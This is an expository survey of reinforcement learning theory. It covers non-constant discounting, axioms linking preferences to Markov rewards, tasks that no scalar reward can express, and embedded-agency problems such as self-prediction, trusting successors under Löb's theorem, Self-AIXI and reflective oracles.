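Discounting at a fixed rate is standard in reinforcement learning, but Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, argues that nobody had shown it to be suitable for every purpose. He gives an example in which an agent walks along a cliff forever. There are three parallel paths, and the agent can jump down one level at a time but cannot climb back up. It assigns these utilities:

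| Walk | Utility |
|---|---|
| low path forever | 100 |
| middle path forever | 0 |
| high path forever | 50 |
| from the middle path, jump to the low path at once | 80 |
| one step along the middle path, then jump | 70 |
| from the high path, jump twice at once | 70 |
| one step along the high path, then jump twice | 60 |

If rewards with a fixed discount factor $\gamma$ produce these utilities, a step along the middle path must have a reward of $70 - 80\gamma$, because that step followed by a walk worth 80 is worth 70. Similarly, a step along the high path must have a reward of $60 - 70\gamma$. The middle path's reward is larger by $10(1-\gamma)$ per step, which adds up to 10 over an endless walk. Staying on the middle path must therefore be worth 10 more than staying on the high path, whatever $\gamma$ is, but the agent values it 50 less. Changing the scale or zero point of the utilities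 doesn't remove the contradiction, because the rewards still make the middle path worth more.

Pitis sees nothing irrational in these preferences. He defines an agent's preferences over pairs of a state and a policy to follow from there, and assumes that the earlier history doesn't affect them. He then adds three axioms to the usual four:

- Irrelevance of unrealisable actions: if two policies produce the same process from some state, the agent is indifferent between them there.
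- Dynamic consistency: the agent ranks its plans for the time after an action in the same way before and after it takes the action.
- Horizon continuity: following a policy for $n$ steps and then switching to another has a utility that approaches the utility of never switching as $n$ grows.

Irrelevance of unrealisable actions ensures that taking an action $a$ and then following a policy $\pi$ has a definite utility $U(s,a\pi)$. Dynamic consistency gives an equation like Bellman's, by the same argument about scale and zero point as before:

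$$U(s, a\pi) = r(s,a) + \Gamma(s,a)\, \mathbb{E}\big[U(s',\pi)\big].$$

Horizon continuity ensures that the distant future eventually stops mattering. For the cliff, we can fit the table by giving the high path a reward of 25 and a discount of 0.5, and the middle path a reward of 0 and a discount of 0.875. The other three actions can all have a discount of 0.9.

The axioms allow some discounts above 1. In another version of the example, an agent that tries to stay on the high path slips to the middle path half the time and then jumps to the low path. If the discount on the high path is 1.2, the utility of trying to stay is $U = 25 + 1.2\,(0.5\,U + 0.5 \times 80)$, so $U = 182.5$. A walk without slips would have infinite utility, but its probability is 0.

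Epstein's framework excludes such discounts because it requires bounded utilities for all histories, including impossible ones. Pitis considers this too strict, since a chess program doesn't need to evaluate an impossible sequence of moves. But without the requirement, the utilities depend heavily on the environment. For example, if the chance of slipping fell to one in six or less, trying to stay on the high path would have infinite expected utility.

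Pitis also shows that for any $\gamma$ below 1, one can choose rewards that give the right optimal policy and the right optimal values. In the cliff example, the optimal policy under these rewards is to jump down immediately, as it should be. However, the rewards can rank the other policies wrongly. With $\gamma = 0.9$, they give staying on the high path a value of −30 and jumping to the middle path and staying there a value of −20. If a landslide then blocks the way down to the low path, an agent that follows these rewards will jump to the middle path and be stuck there. Under its designer's real preferences, that outcome is worth −2, while staying on the high path is worth 50.

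Interest in variable discounting continues, and *AdaGamma (2026)* is a recent paper on discounts that depend on the state.

### Reading the discount off the agent's choices

Bowling and colleagues state an axiom about the discount directly. They define preferences on interaction histories, so a transition $t$ is now an observation and an action. Suppose the agent prefers $A$ to $B$, and that when $t$ comes first, the difference between them matters $\gamma(t)$ times as much:

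$$u(t \cdot A) - u(t \cdot B) = \gamma(t)\,\big[u(A) - u(B)\big].$$

Moving the negative terms to the other side and dividing by $1 + \gamma(t)$ turns both sides into expected utilities of lotteries. The same condition is therefore a statement about preferences alone, which Bowling and colleagues call temporal $\gamma$-indifference:

$$\tfrac{1}{1+\gamma(t)}(t \cdot A) + \tfrac{\gamma(t)}{1+\gamma(t)}B \;\sim\; \tfrac{1}{1+\gamma(t)}(t \cdot B) + \tfrac{\gamma(t)}{1+\gamma(t)}A.$$

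If $\gamma(t) = 1$, this is the coin test again, in which the agent doesn't care which of two equally likely histories gets an extra step.

Their theorem is that an agent satisfies this axiom and the usual four if and only if its utility function has the form $u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$, with $\gamma(t)$ between 0 and 1. The equation follows from the axiom when $B$ is the empty history, whose utility is 0, and $r(t)$ is defined as the utility of $t$ alone. Conversely, the equation implies that $u(t \cdot h) - \gamma(t)\,u(h)$ is the same for every $h$, and rearranging this gives the axiom.

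The axiom is close to a restatement of the theorem's conclusion. When $\gamma(t)$ is positive, the axiom differs from memorylessness only in excluding values above 1. It also allows $\gamma(t) = 0$, which makes the agent indifferent to everything after $t$, as at the end of a game. Its main advantage is that one theorem covers undiscounted totals, discounted totals and tasks that end. A fixed discount factor follows only if the same number satisfies the axiom for every transition. Even a game with ordinary discounting does not meet this condition, because the discount is 0 at the last move and positive before it.

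Comparing a transition with the same transition twice in a row gives the discount. Since $u(t \cdot t) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,r(t)$, the discount is $u(t \cdot t)/r(t) - 1$ whenever the reward isn't 0. Bowling and colleagues describe an algorithm that recovers the rewards and discounts from preferences between such short histories. It assumes that the agent satisfies the axioms, and people often don't. Someone may prefer \$110 in 101 days to \$100 in 100 days, but take \$100 today over \$110 tomorrow. This violates memorylessness, because the two choices differ only in the 100 days of waiting that come first.

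### Tasks that no reward can express

A designer may have a task for an agent to carry out but no complete ranking of lotteries. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) imagine a designer who knows a finite environment and its discount factor and chooses rewards for a learning agent. They consider three kinds of task: a set of acceptable policies, a partial ranking of policies, and a partial ranking of histories of a fixed length. They prove that each kind includes tasks that no Markov reward can express.

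Some of these failures are harmless. Alice may accept only one of two policies that differ only in a state Bob never reaches. Both policies produce the same histories, so no reward can separate them. Pitis's axiom about unrealisable actions excludes such preferences.

A more serious case arises with only two states and two actions in each. Here, 12 means the policy that takes action 1 in the first state and action 2 in the second. Alice wants Bob to take the same action in both states, so she accepts 11 and 22 but not 12 or 21. Suppose that, with a discount factor between 0 and 1, some reward function makes both 11 and 22 optimal from the start.

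If 11 and 22 both visit both states, each must choose an action that attains the maximum in the Bellman equation in each state, because a worse action would lower its value at the start. Both actions therefore attain the maximum in both states, so 12 and 21 are optimal too. If 11 or 22 never reaches one of the states, changing its action there gives either 12 or 21, and that policy is also optimal because the change has no effect on what happens. In either case, at least one policy that Alice rejects is optimal.

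The proof works for any transition probabilities. Abel and colleagues' version requires different actions in the two states, which is the same problem with the actions in one state relabelled. They give a more natural example on a grid, where Alice wants Bob to keep moving in one direction but doesn't care which. For the same reason as in the naming problem, some rankings of histories can't be written as rewards.

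Abel and colleagues test whether a task is expressible by writing a policy's value as the sum of its occupancies, each multiplied by the corresponding reward. The requirement that one policy be better than another is then a linear inequality in the unknown rewards. Linear programming, a standard method for solving such inequalities, either finds suitable rewards or shows that there are none.

For a set of acceptable policies, the algorithm checks only the "fringe", which consists of the unacceptable policies that differ from an acceptable one in a single state. With four states and three actions, there are 81 deterministic policies, but each differs from only eight others in a single state. Checking the fringe is enough because one can improve any policy, one state at a time, until it is optimal. If every fringe policy is worse than every acceptable one, the optimal policy must be acceptable,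 so improving an unacceptable policy in this way passes through a fringe policy. The unacceptable policy is no better than that fringe policy, so it is worse than all the acceptable ones.

The algorithm runs in polynomial time, but only if Alice can use any real number as a reward. If she can use only a fixed, finite set of values, such as 0 and 1, a version of the problem is NP-hard, so probably no efficient algorithm solves every case. Alice also has to know which environment Bob will act in, because some tasks can be expressed in each of several environments, but not with the same rewards in all of them.

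Abel and colleagues then tested how common these failures are. For each setting, they generated 200 random tasks, each defined by a set of acceptable policies, usually in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly all settings, some tasks were inexpressible. More tasks were expressible when the acceptable policies had to be better than all others but didn't have to be equally good, and fewer were expressible when the acceptable policies differed more from each other. These results don't show how often a real task would be inexpressible, because the tasks were generated at random and may not resemble what designers want.

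In another experiment, a learning program moved around a small grid containing a goal and a fire, and sometimes slipped sideways. Abel and colleagues counted only two very cautious policies as acceptable. Rewards from their algorithm quickly led the program to one of these policies, while the usual rewards of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire led to slightly different behaviour. They acknowledge that the speed isn't surprising, because their rewards already contained detailed information about the right actions.

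### What memory repairs and what it costs

Alice's two-state task becomes expressible if the state includes Bob's last action. She can then give a reward of 1 whenever he repeats it and 0 otherwise, including for his first action. The optimal behaviours are exactly "always 1" and "always 2".

The same repair works on the grid, but it adds states. With 100 cells and four directions, there are 400 combinations of cell and last move, plus the start, so the number of deterministic policies grows from $4^{100}$ to more than $4^{400}$. What Bob learns about a cell when he arrives from the south doesn't automatically carry over to when he arrives from the west.

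For other goals, it may be hard to find a small memory that is enough. Pitis merges two histories into one state if they end in the same place and lead to the same preferences over policies. No smaller state would make these preferences independent of the past, but there may be infinitely many such states even when the original process has only a few.

It also matters whether the designer or the agent has the memory. Bowling and colleagues allow the designer to observe more than the agent, so Alice could keep track of the past and reward Bob accordingly. But if Bob's state leaves out something the rewards depend on, he gets different rewards for what looks to him like the same step. In the naming problem, he would still be right only half the time.

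If the state is the whole history, rewards can represent even Shah's utility function for the twitching robot. The reward hypothesis is therefore a substantial claim only for a particular, limited state.

### Goals that violate the other axioms

Adding memory cannot make an agent satisfy the expected utility axioms. Bowling and colleagues show that constrained goals can violate independence. For example, an agent might maximise production as long as the probability of an accident is at most 10 percent. If it can make 1 unit safely, or 2 units with a 15 percent chance of an accident, it chooses the safe option. If a fair coin first decides whether the machine runs at all, the risky option has only a 7.5 percent chance of an accident, so the agent plans to take it. But if the coin flip starts the machine, the risk is 15 percent again and the agent prefers the safe option.

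Penalising variance causes a similar problem. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, an agent receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses between 0 and 1. With a large enough penalty, its best policy is to choose the opposite of what it received, which requires memory. They attribute the failure to temporal indifference and repair it by enlarging the state. The larger state makes the best policy expressible, but not the agent's whole ranking of lotteries, because the penalty also violates independence. If the agent subtracts four times the variance from the mean, it ranks a fair coin toss between 0 and 1 below a certain 0. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) continues the work on risk-sensitive agents, with more general discounting.

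Another option is to use several rewards at once. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) shows that, for any set of deterministic policies, some set of rewards can characterise it. For Alice's task, suppose Bob visits each state once and there is no discounting. She could score +1 for action 1 in the first state and −1 for action 1 in the second, and require a total of 0. The policies 11 and 22 meet this requirement, while 12 and 21 do not. A policy that tosses a coin in each state also has an expected total of 0, so the test works only if Bob's policy is deterministic.

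*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) drops the continuity axiom but keeps memorylessness. The rewards are then lists of numbers, and matrices replace the multipliers. The agent compares expected totals of the first number and uses the second only to break ties. An agent that put avoiding accidents first and production second would rarely have a reason to consider production, since almost any action changes the probability of an accident at least slightly.

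*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) objects that a single reward cannot represent incomparable goals, such as the egg and the album for Thornley's agent.

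## Agents that are part of the world they model, 2013–2025

All the agents described so far, whatever their preferences, choose a policy from outside the world. The formula for the probability of a history assumes that the transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s,a)$ are the same whichever policy the agent picks, and that they exist for every available action, including actions the agent never takes. These assumptions cause no trouble when the state is a stock level, but they can when the state describes the whole world, because it then includes the program that picks the action.

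Suppose the state of the upgradable machine includes its control program, which is either a worker that always works or an upgrader that upgrades at once. If the machine is basic and its program is a worker, the laws of nature determine that it works and stays basic. Because the state already determines the action, the process is a Markov chain without decisions, and it yields a single lottery over histories instead of a set of lotteries to choose from. The same laws determine what happens to a basic machine with an upgrader, but that is a different starting state, not an option for the worker.

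*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) compares two agents, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei plays a video game, which for him is a function from button presses to pixels. He can hold every possible game in his mind and never has to think about himself. Emmy lives inside the environment she is trying to improve. She has no function like this for her environment, and she is smaller than it and made of the same kind of parts. An MDP describes Alexei's situation rather than Emmy's. Demski and Garrabrant call agents like Alexei "dualistic" and include AIXI, which plans over all computable environments, among them.

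### A fixed channel between agent and world

In an MDP, the world cannot interfere with how the agent picks its actions. *Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) describes a robot that cleans up a nuclear disaster site, where radiation in some rooms can flip bits in the robot's memory and make it misbehave.

Suppose a robot can either clean a corridor, which is worth 3, or enter a radioactive room. In the room, it can do work worth 10 if its program stays intact, but with probability 0.5 the radiation makes it knock over a barrel, which is worth −10. Entering is therefore worth 0 on average, so the robot should stay in the corridor. Dynamic programming values entering at 10, because it assumes the robot will take the best action available afterwards. Wyeth argues that AIXI would go back in after each accident and never learn to stay out, because it plans its later actions instead of predicting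 them.

One repair is to move the boundary between agent and environment. Wyeth and Hutter's "hardened" version of AIXI recalculates at every step which actions it would have chosen, and treats any difference from what it did as an effect of the environment. This works as long as the radiation can't affect the recalculation itself.

The separation between agent and environment also fails when the environment contains a copy of the agent. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) considers two identical deterministic programs in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets 0. If the other program cooperates with a fixed probability $p$, cooperating has an expected payoff of $2p$ and defecting has $2p+1$, so defecting is always better. An MDP needs such a fixed $p$ for its transition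 probabilities. But the two programs always make the same choice, so a policy of cooperating gets 2 and a policy of defecting gets 1.

Many decision theorists still consider it rational for a program to defect against its copy in a prisoner's dilemma, because neither program's action causes the other's. Soares and Fallenstein disagree, and point out that cooperating can yield more even if the copy is imperfect. Against an opponent that takes the same action 90 percent of the time, cooperating yields 1.8 on average and defecting yields 1.2.

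### A model smaller than the world

An agent inside the world has to store its model in some part of that world. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) treats the agent as an automaton that its environment simulates, and bounds the agent's capacity by the size of its internal state space. For example, an agent whose memory consists of 20 binary features of a much larger world has only about a million internal states.

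This undermines the usual guarantee that a Bayesian agent's predictions converge to the truth if its prior gives the true environment a positive probability. Suppose an agent considers only two hypotheses, that upgrades succeed with probability 0.8 or with probability 0.4, and thinks them equally likely. In fact, successes and failures alternate. Each success-failure pair has probability $0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.16$ under the first hypothesis and $0.4 \times 0.6 = 0.24$ under the second. After 20 upgrades the agent is 98 percent sure that the success probability is 0.4, and it will never predict the alternation.

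Even an agent with unlimited computing power can have this problem if the world contains others like it. AIXI considers every environment whose probabilities a program can approximate from below, but no program can approximate AIXI in this way, so an environment containing another AIXI is not among its hypotheses. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, explain why adding the missing hypothesis doesn't help. If agent 2 adds agent 1's policy to its hypotheses, its own best policy may change to one that agent 1 has not considered. Agent 1 then has to add that policy, which may change its own best policy, and so on. The agents need a class of hypotheses that already contains the best policies for agents that use it. Game theorists call finding such a class the grain of truth problem.

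### What would have happened

An agent chooses an action by comparing what would happen under each one. Soares and Fallenstein ask how it could do this if both the agent and its environment are deterministic. A complete description of the world then implies which action the agent will take, so any description in which it takes a different one contradicts the facts.

Evidential decision theory evaluates an action by conditioning on the agent's taking it. If a worker program is certain not to upgrade, the probability that the machine becomes improved, given an upgrade, is

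$$P(\text{improved} \mid \text{upgrade}) = \frac{P(\text{improved and upgrade})}{P(\text{upgrade})} = \frac{0}{0}.$$

A little randomness gives every action a nonzero probability, but conditioning on an action can still misjudge its value. Suppose the program works unless a cosmic ray hits it, in which case it upgrades, and such rays often damage the machine too, so only 30 percent of these upgrades succeed. Over three steps, conditioning gives upgrading a value of $0.3 \times 4 = 1.2$, compared with 3 for working. A deliberate upgrade would succeed with probability 0.8 and be worth $0.8 \times 4 = 3.2$. Conditioning uses the success rate of accidental upgrades, but the agent needs the rate for upgrades it chooses.

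Causal decision theory instead sets the action independently of its causes and works out the effects, which gives the right answer of 3.2 here. People usually interpret an MDP's transition probabilities this way. Soares and Fallenstein object that the method needs the action to be a single variable in a causal model, whereas an accurate model represents the machine's transistors. If the modeller changes only the motor's command, the model describes a world in which the program computed "work" and the machine upgraded anyway. The model then omits other effects of deciding to upgrade, such as the heat from a computation that might have taken longer.

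The two theories can also lead to expensive mistakes. In one of Soares and Fallenstein's examples, an agent that owns shares faces a 0.4 percent chance of a scandal that would cost it \$150 million. An honest researcher knows whether there is a scandal and can predict the agent perfectly. He sends a letter asking for \$100 million only if there is no scandal and the agent will pay, or there is a scandal and the agent will refuse. An agent that conditions on its action pays when it gets the letter, because paying is evidence that there is no scandal. Its expected loss is $0.996 \times 100 + 0.004 \times 150 = 100.2$ million dollars. An agent that always refuses has an expected loss of $0.004 \times 150 = 0.6$ million dollars.

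A causal agent refuses to pay here, but it gives in to a different threat. A researcher builds a virus that will cost the agent \$150 million unless it pays \$100 million, and releases the virus only if he is sure that the agent will pay. Once the virus is out, paying is cheaper. Choosing a whole policy in advance solves both problems, because an agent with a policy of refusing never faces the virus and gets the letter only if there is a scandal. But to compare policies, the agent must know how the world would respond to policies it doesn't have, which is the original question.

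Demski and Garrabrant describe a stranger problem for agents that reason by proof. Their agent can take a \$5 bill or a \$10 bill. It searches for a proof of what it will get in each case, takes the \$5 if it finds a proof that this is worth more, and otherwise takes the \$10. Let $\varphi$ be the sentence "if the agent takes the \$5 it gets \$5, and if it takes the \$10 it gets \$0".

1. If $\varphi$ is provable and the agent searches for long enough, it finds the proof and takes the 5.
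2. It then gets 5, so the first half of $\varphi$ is true. The second half is also true, because in logic an "if" statement about something that doesn't happen counts as true.
3. So if $\varphi$ is provable, $\varphi$ is true, and the agent's proof system can prove this.
4. By a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, a system that can prove "if $\varphi$ is provable, then $\varphi$" can also prove $\varphi$.

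The agent therefore finds the proof and takes the 5. More thinking time doesn't correct the error, and neither does experience, because the agent never takes the 10. The outcome depends on how the agent searches, since it takes the 5 only because Demski and Garrabrant made the 10 its default when it finds no proof.

Ordinary programs avoid this difficulty because their models don't include the programs themselves. A chess program evaluates moves it will never make by applying the rules to a board that doesn't contain the program. Soares and Fallenstein accept that treating the action as basic may be a good shortcut in practice. The difficulty arises for agents that know a lot about themselves, as a self-improving agent must.

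### Trusting a successor

Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent judges its possible successors by its present goals, and it knows what each of them would do. An agent usually cannot know this about a successor that reasons better than it does, because if it did, it could already do the successor's reasoning itself. It needs some general reason to trust the successor. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), Yudkowsky and Herreshoff study an agent that takes an action $b$ only if its proof system $T$ proves that $b$ achieves its goal $G$. The agent wants to build a successor that follows the same rule with the same proof system.

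Write $\Box\varphi$ for "$T$ proves $\varphi$". The agent can reason as follows:

1. From the successor's code, it can prove that the successor takes an action $b$ only if $\Box(b \to G)$.
2. To approve the successor, it must prove that whichever action $b$ the successor takes, $G$ follows.
3. It therefore needs $\Box(b \to G) \to (b \to G)$ for every action the successor might take.
4. By Löb's theorem, $T$ proves this only for actions for which it already proves $b \to G$.

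The agent can therefore trust its successor only about actions that it has checked for itself.

Löb's theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, by which no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. Suppose $T$ proves $\Box\varphi \to \varphi$. If we add "not $\varphi$" to $T$ as an axiom, the larger system proves that $T$ doesn't prove $\varphi$, which is equivalent to the larger system being consistent. Since the larger system proves its own consistency, it must be inconsistent, which means that $T$ alone already proves $\varphi$. A system that proved $\Box\varphi \to \varphi$ for every $\varphi$ would therefore prove $0=1$.

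An agent could instead give its successor a weaker proof system than its own. Let $T_0$ be ordinary arithmetic, and let each $T_{n+1}$ add to $T_n$ the assumption that whatever $T_n$ proves is true. An agent that uses $T_5$ can then approve a successor that uses $T_4$. But after five generations the successor uses $T_0$, and the sequence has no weaker system for it to pass on. Each generation can also prove less than the one before, which conflicts with the goal of self-improvement.

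A proposal by Benja Fallenstein lets all generations use the same system. It adds to arithmetic a whole number $\kappa$ whose value is left unspecified. If $\kappa$ is positive, a proof of $\varphi(\kappa)$ lets the agent conclude $\varphi(\kappa-1)$, but not $\varphi(\kappa)$ itself. This rule is sound for every value of $\kappa$, because it allows nothing when $\kappa$ is 0, and if everything the system proves is true for $\kappa = n$, the rule never leads to a false conclusion for $\kappa = n+1$. An agent can use it for a goal such as "the machine doesn't break in the next $\kappa$ steps", which is met if the machine survives this step and the successor guarantees the remaining $\kappa-1$.

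The drawback is that an agent cannot delegate a goal that has no deadline, such as pressing a button at some point. This restriction may be desirable. Suppose agents in an endless series could fully trust successors with the same proof system. The first could argue that its successor will act only on a proof that someone presses the button, so someone will press it and the first agent does not need to do so now. Every later agent could argue the same way, and then nobody would ever press it.

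Real machines don't act only on proof, and Löb's theorem doesn't prevent an agent from being 99 percent confident in its successor. But the agent still needs a reason for that confidence, and Demski and Garrabrant list trust in more capable reasoners as an open problem.

### Self-AIXI

Another approach is for the agent to predict its own behaviour from experience, as it predicts everything else. Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, in *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (2023), define an agent called Self-AIXI. Like AIXI, it has a mixture $\xi$ of environments. It also has a mixture $\zeta$ of policies, which it updates on its own actions by Bayes's rule. Its action is

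$$a_t = \arg\max_a Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h_{<t}, a),$$

where $Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}$ is the expected discounted reward if the agent takes $a$ now and afterwards behaves as $\zeta$ predicts. AIXI's formula has a maximum at every later step, but this one has a maximum only at the current step. Self-AIXI therefore drops the assumption that an agent can settle its later actions now.

The rule resembles the improvement step in Howard's policy iteration, with the agent's prediction of its own actions in place of the old policy. As the agent's actions improve, $\zeta$ learns to predict the improved actions, and the agent uses the updated prediction to make its next choice.

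Catt and colleagues prove that the expected difference in value between Self-AIXI and AIXI, judged by the mixture $\xi$, shrinks to zero in every environment in the class. The proof requires that the agent's own policy be among the policies it considers, and that the agent be "sensible off-policy", which roughly means that its behaviour is not much further from optimal after an unusual action than on its usual path. They conjecture that the second condition holds except in exotic cases. They also compared practical approximations of the two agents in five environments, and the one based on Self-AIXI did better in three and equally well in the other two.

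Wyeth is more critical of the second condition, which he thinks comes close to assuming the conclusion. In his example, an agent that swims well wants to reach another island. If arriving is worth 10, staying 9 and drowning 0, AIXI would plan to jump in and swim. An agent that predicts its own actions may give itself only a 0.8 chance of swimming once it is in the water, since it could also choose to sink. Jumping is then worth 8, so the agent stays on the island and never finds out that it would have swum. But the same lack of self-trust can save the cleaning robot, which can learn from its accidents what it does in radioactive rooms.

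### Reflective oracles

Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, use a reflective oracle to construct a class of policies that contains Self-AIXI's own policy, which Catt and colleagues had not done. An oracle is an imaginary device that answers a program's questions. A reflective oracle answers questions about whether a given program outputs 1 with probability above some number $p$, even if that program consults the same oracle. If the probability is exactly $p$, the oracle may answer at random.

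The oracle's randomness prevents a contradiction. A program could query the oracle about whether it will itself output 1 with probability above one half, and then do the opposite. Either definite answer would be wrong. But if the oracle answers "yes" half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly one half, and in that case the oracle may answer at random.

With such an oracle, an agent's best policy is a program of the same kind as those it reasons about. Wyeth and colleagues prove that the resulting class contains every computable policy and a version of Self-AIXI. This satisfies the first of Catt and colleagues' conditions, but they say that nobody has shown the second condition for any pair of classes. Some reflective oracles are limit computable, so a program could approximate these agents, though it could never determine how close its approximation was.

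The oracle also helps when the whole world is not among the agent's hypotheses. Suppose every second bit in a sequence repeats the bit before it, while the others follow no computable rule. Solomonoff's original predictor can fail to learn even the repetition. Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, proves that a predictor with a reflective oracle learns it. The proof compares the predictor with a hypothesis that predicts a repetition at every second bit and copies the predictor's forecasts elsewhere. The oracle makes this one of the predictor's hypotheses, so the predictor's total loss can exceed the hypothesis's loss by at most the length of the hypothesis's description, plus a constant. If the description takes 20 bits, the predictor can give a repeated bit even odds only about 20 times, plus the constant. An agent can therefore learn part of a world that it cannot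 model completely, although this predictor is too powerful to fit inside a computable world.

### Beliefs about universes that contain the agent

Self-AIXI's beliefs about itself and about its environment are separate, so it learns nothing from its own choice about what a copy will do. Meulemans and colleagues drop this separation. Their agent has beliefs about whole "universes", each of which gives probabilities for both the agent's actions and its percepts. An MDP together with a policy is a special case. If $\rho$ is the agent's mixture of universes, $\rho(a \mid h)$ is its model of itself and $\rho(e \mid h,a)$ is its model of the environment. The agent looks for the policy with the highest value when percepts follow $\rho(e \mid h,a)$. Because this is a conditional probability, the agent treats its own action as evidence about which universe it is in.

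Suppose an agent in the Prisoner's Dilemma believes that its opponent is an exact copy of itself with probability $c$, and otherwise cooperates half the time. If the agent's action gives no evidence about whether the opponent is a copy, cooperating is worth $2c + (1-c) = 1 + c$ and defecting is worth $c + 2(1-c) = 2 - c$. The agent therefore cooperates if $c$ is above one half.

Meulemans and colleagues prove that if the true universe has a positive weight in $\rho$, the agent's predictions converge to the truth. In a group of such agents, each agent's behaviour converges to being nearly optimal only according to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its actions are linked to those of others. Convergence to an equilibrium based on the true links requires further conditions. They also construct classes of universes that contain these agents, both with a reflective oracle and with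 a new device that lets programs consult the universal predictor. They show that a prior that favours simple universes always makes the agent's policy informative about its environment, because a universe with several similar agents has a shorter description.

To avoid dividing by zero, Meulemans and colleagues require $\rho$ to give every history and action a positive probability. Including one completely random universe is enough to define the conditional probabilities, but they can still be wrong. Suppose an agent gives a weight of 0.99 to a universe in which it always chooses to work, and 0.01 to one in which all actions and percepts are coin tosses. It can upgrade only in the random universe, so it predicts that an upgrade would succeed with probability 0.5, whatever would really follow. The cosmic rays example has the same problem. The blackmail letter is another reason for caution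 about conditioning on one's own action. Meulemans and colleagues chose this method partly because it makes cooperation possible and partly because current AI models estimate conditional probabilities.

Wyeth combines a single set of beliefs about actions and percepts with a reflective oracle, and lets the agent plan only one step ahead. He asks when such an agent does as well as one that plans all its actions. It always does if its beliefs are exactly right after every history, including those its policy avoids. The agent then knows that no single change of action would improve its policy, and by Howard's argument the policy is optimal.

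He also stated a theorem for agents that are nearly certain of themselves. In a deterministic environment, an agent whose beliefs give a weight of at least $1-\delta$ to the true environment and its own policy was supposed to be within $\varepsilon$ of optimal, for a small enough $\delta$. Wyeth has since marked the theorem as broken, because the agent may underestimate the value of actions it doesn't take. In the islands example, an agent may be 99.9 percent sure that it will follow its policy of staying ashore. Jumping would depart from that policy, so the agent's prediction of what it would do in the water comes entirely from the other 0.1 percent of its beliefs. If it predicts that it would sink in all of those cases, it stays ashore, however small $\delta$ is. Full sequential planning therefore follows from perfect self-knowledge, but no proof yet extends this to near-certainty.

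These agents are also still larger than their worlds. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls unlimited computing power the main limitation of AIXI with a reflective oracle, and leaves open how such an agent would treat recursive self-improvement. Because its computing power is already unlimited, the agent would gain nothing from faster hardware or a more efficient program, which are among the first improvements a real machine could make to itself.
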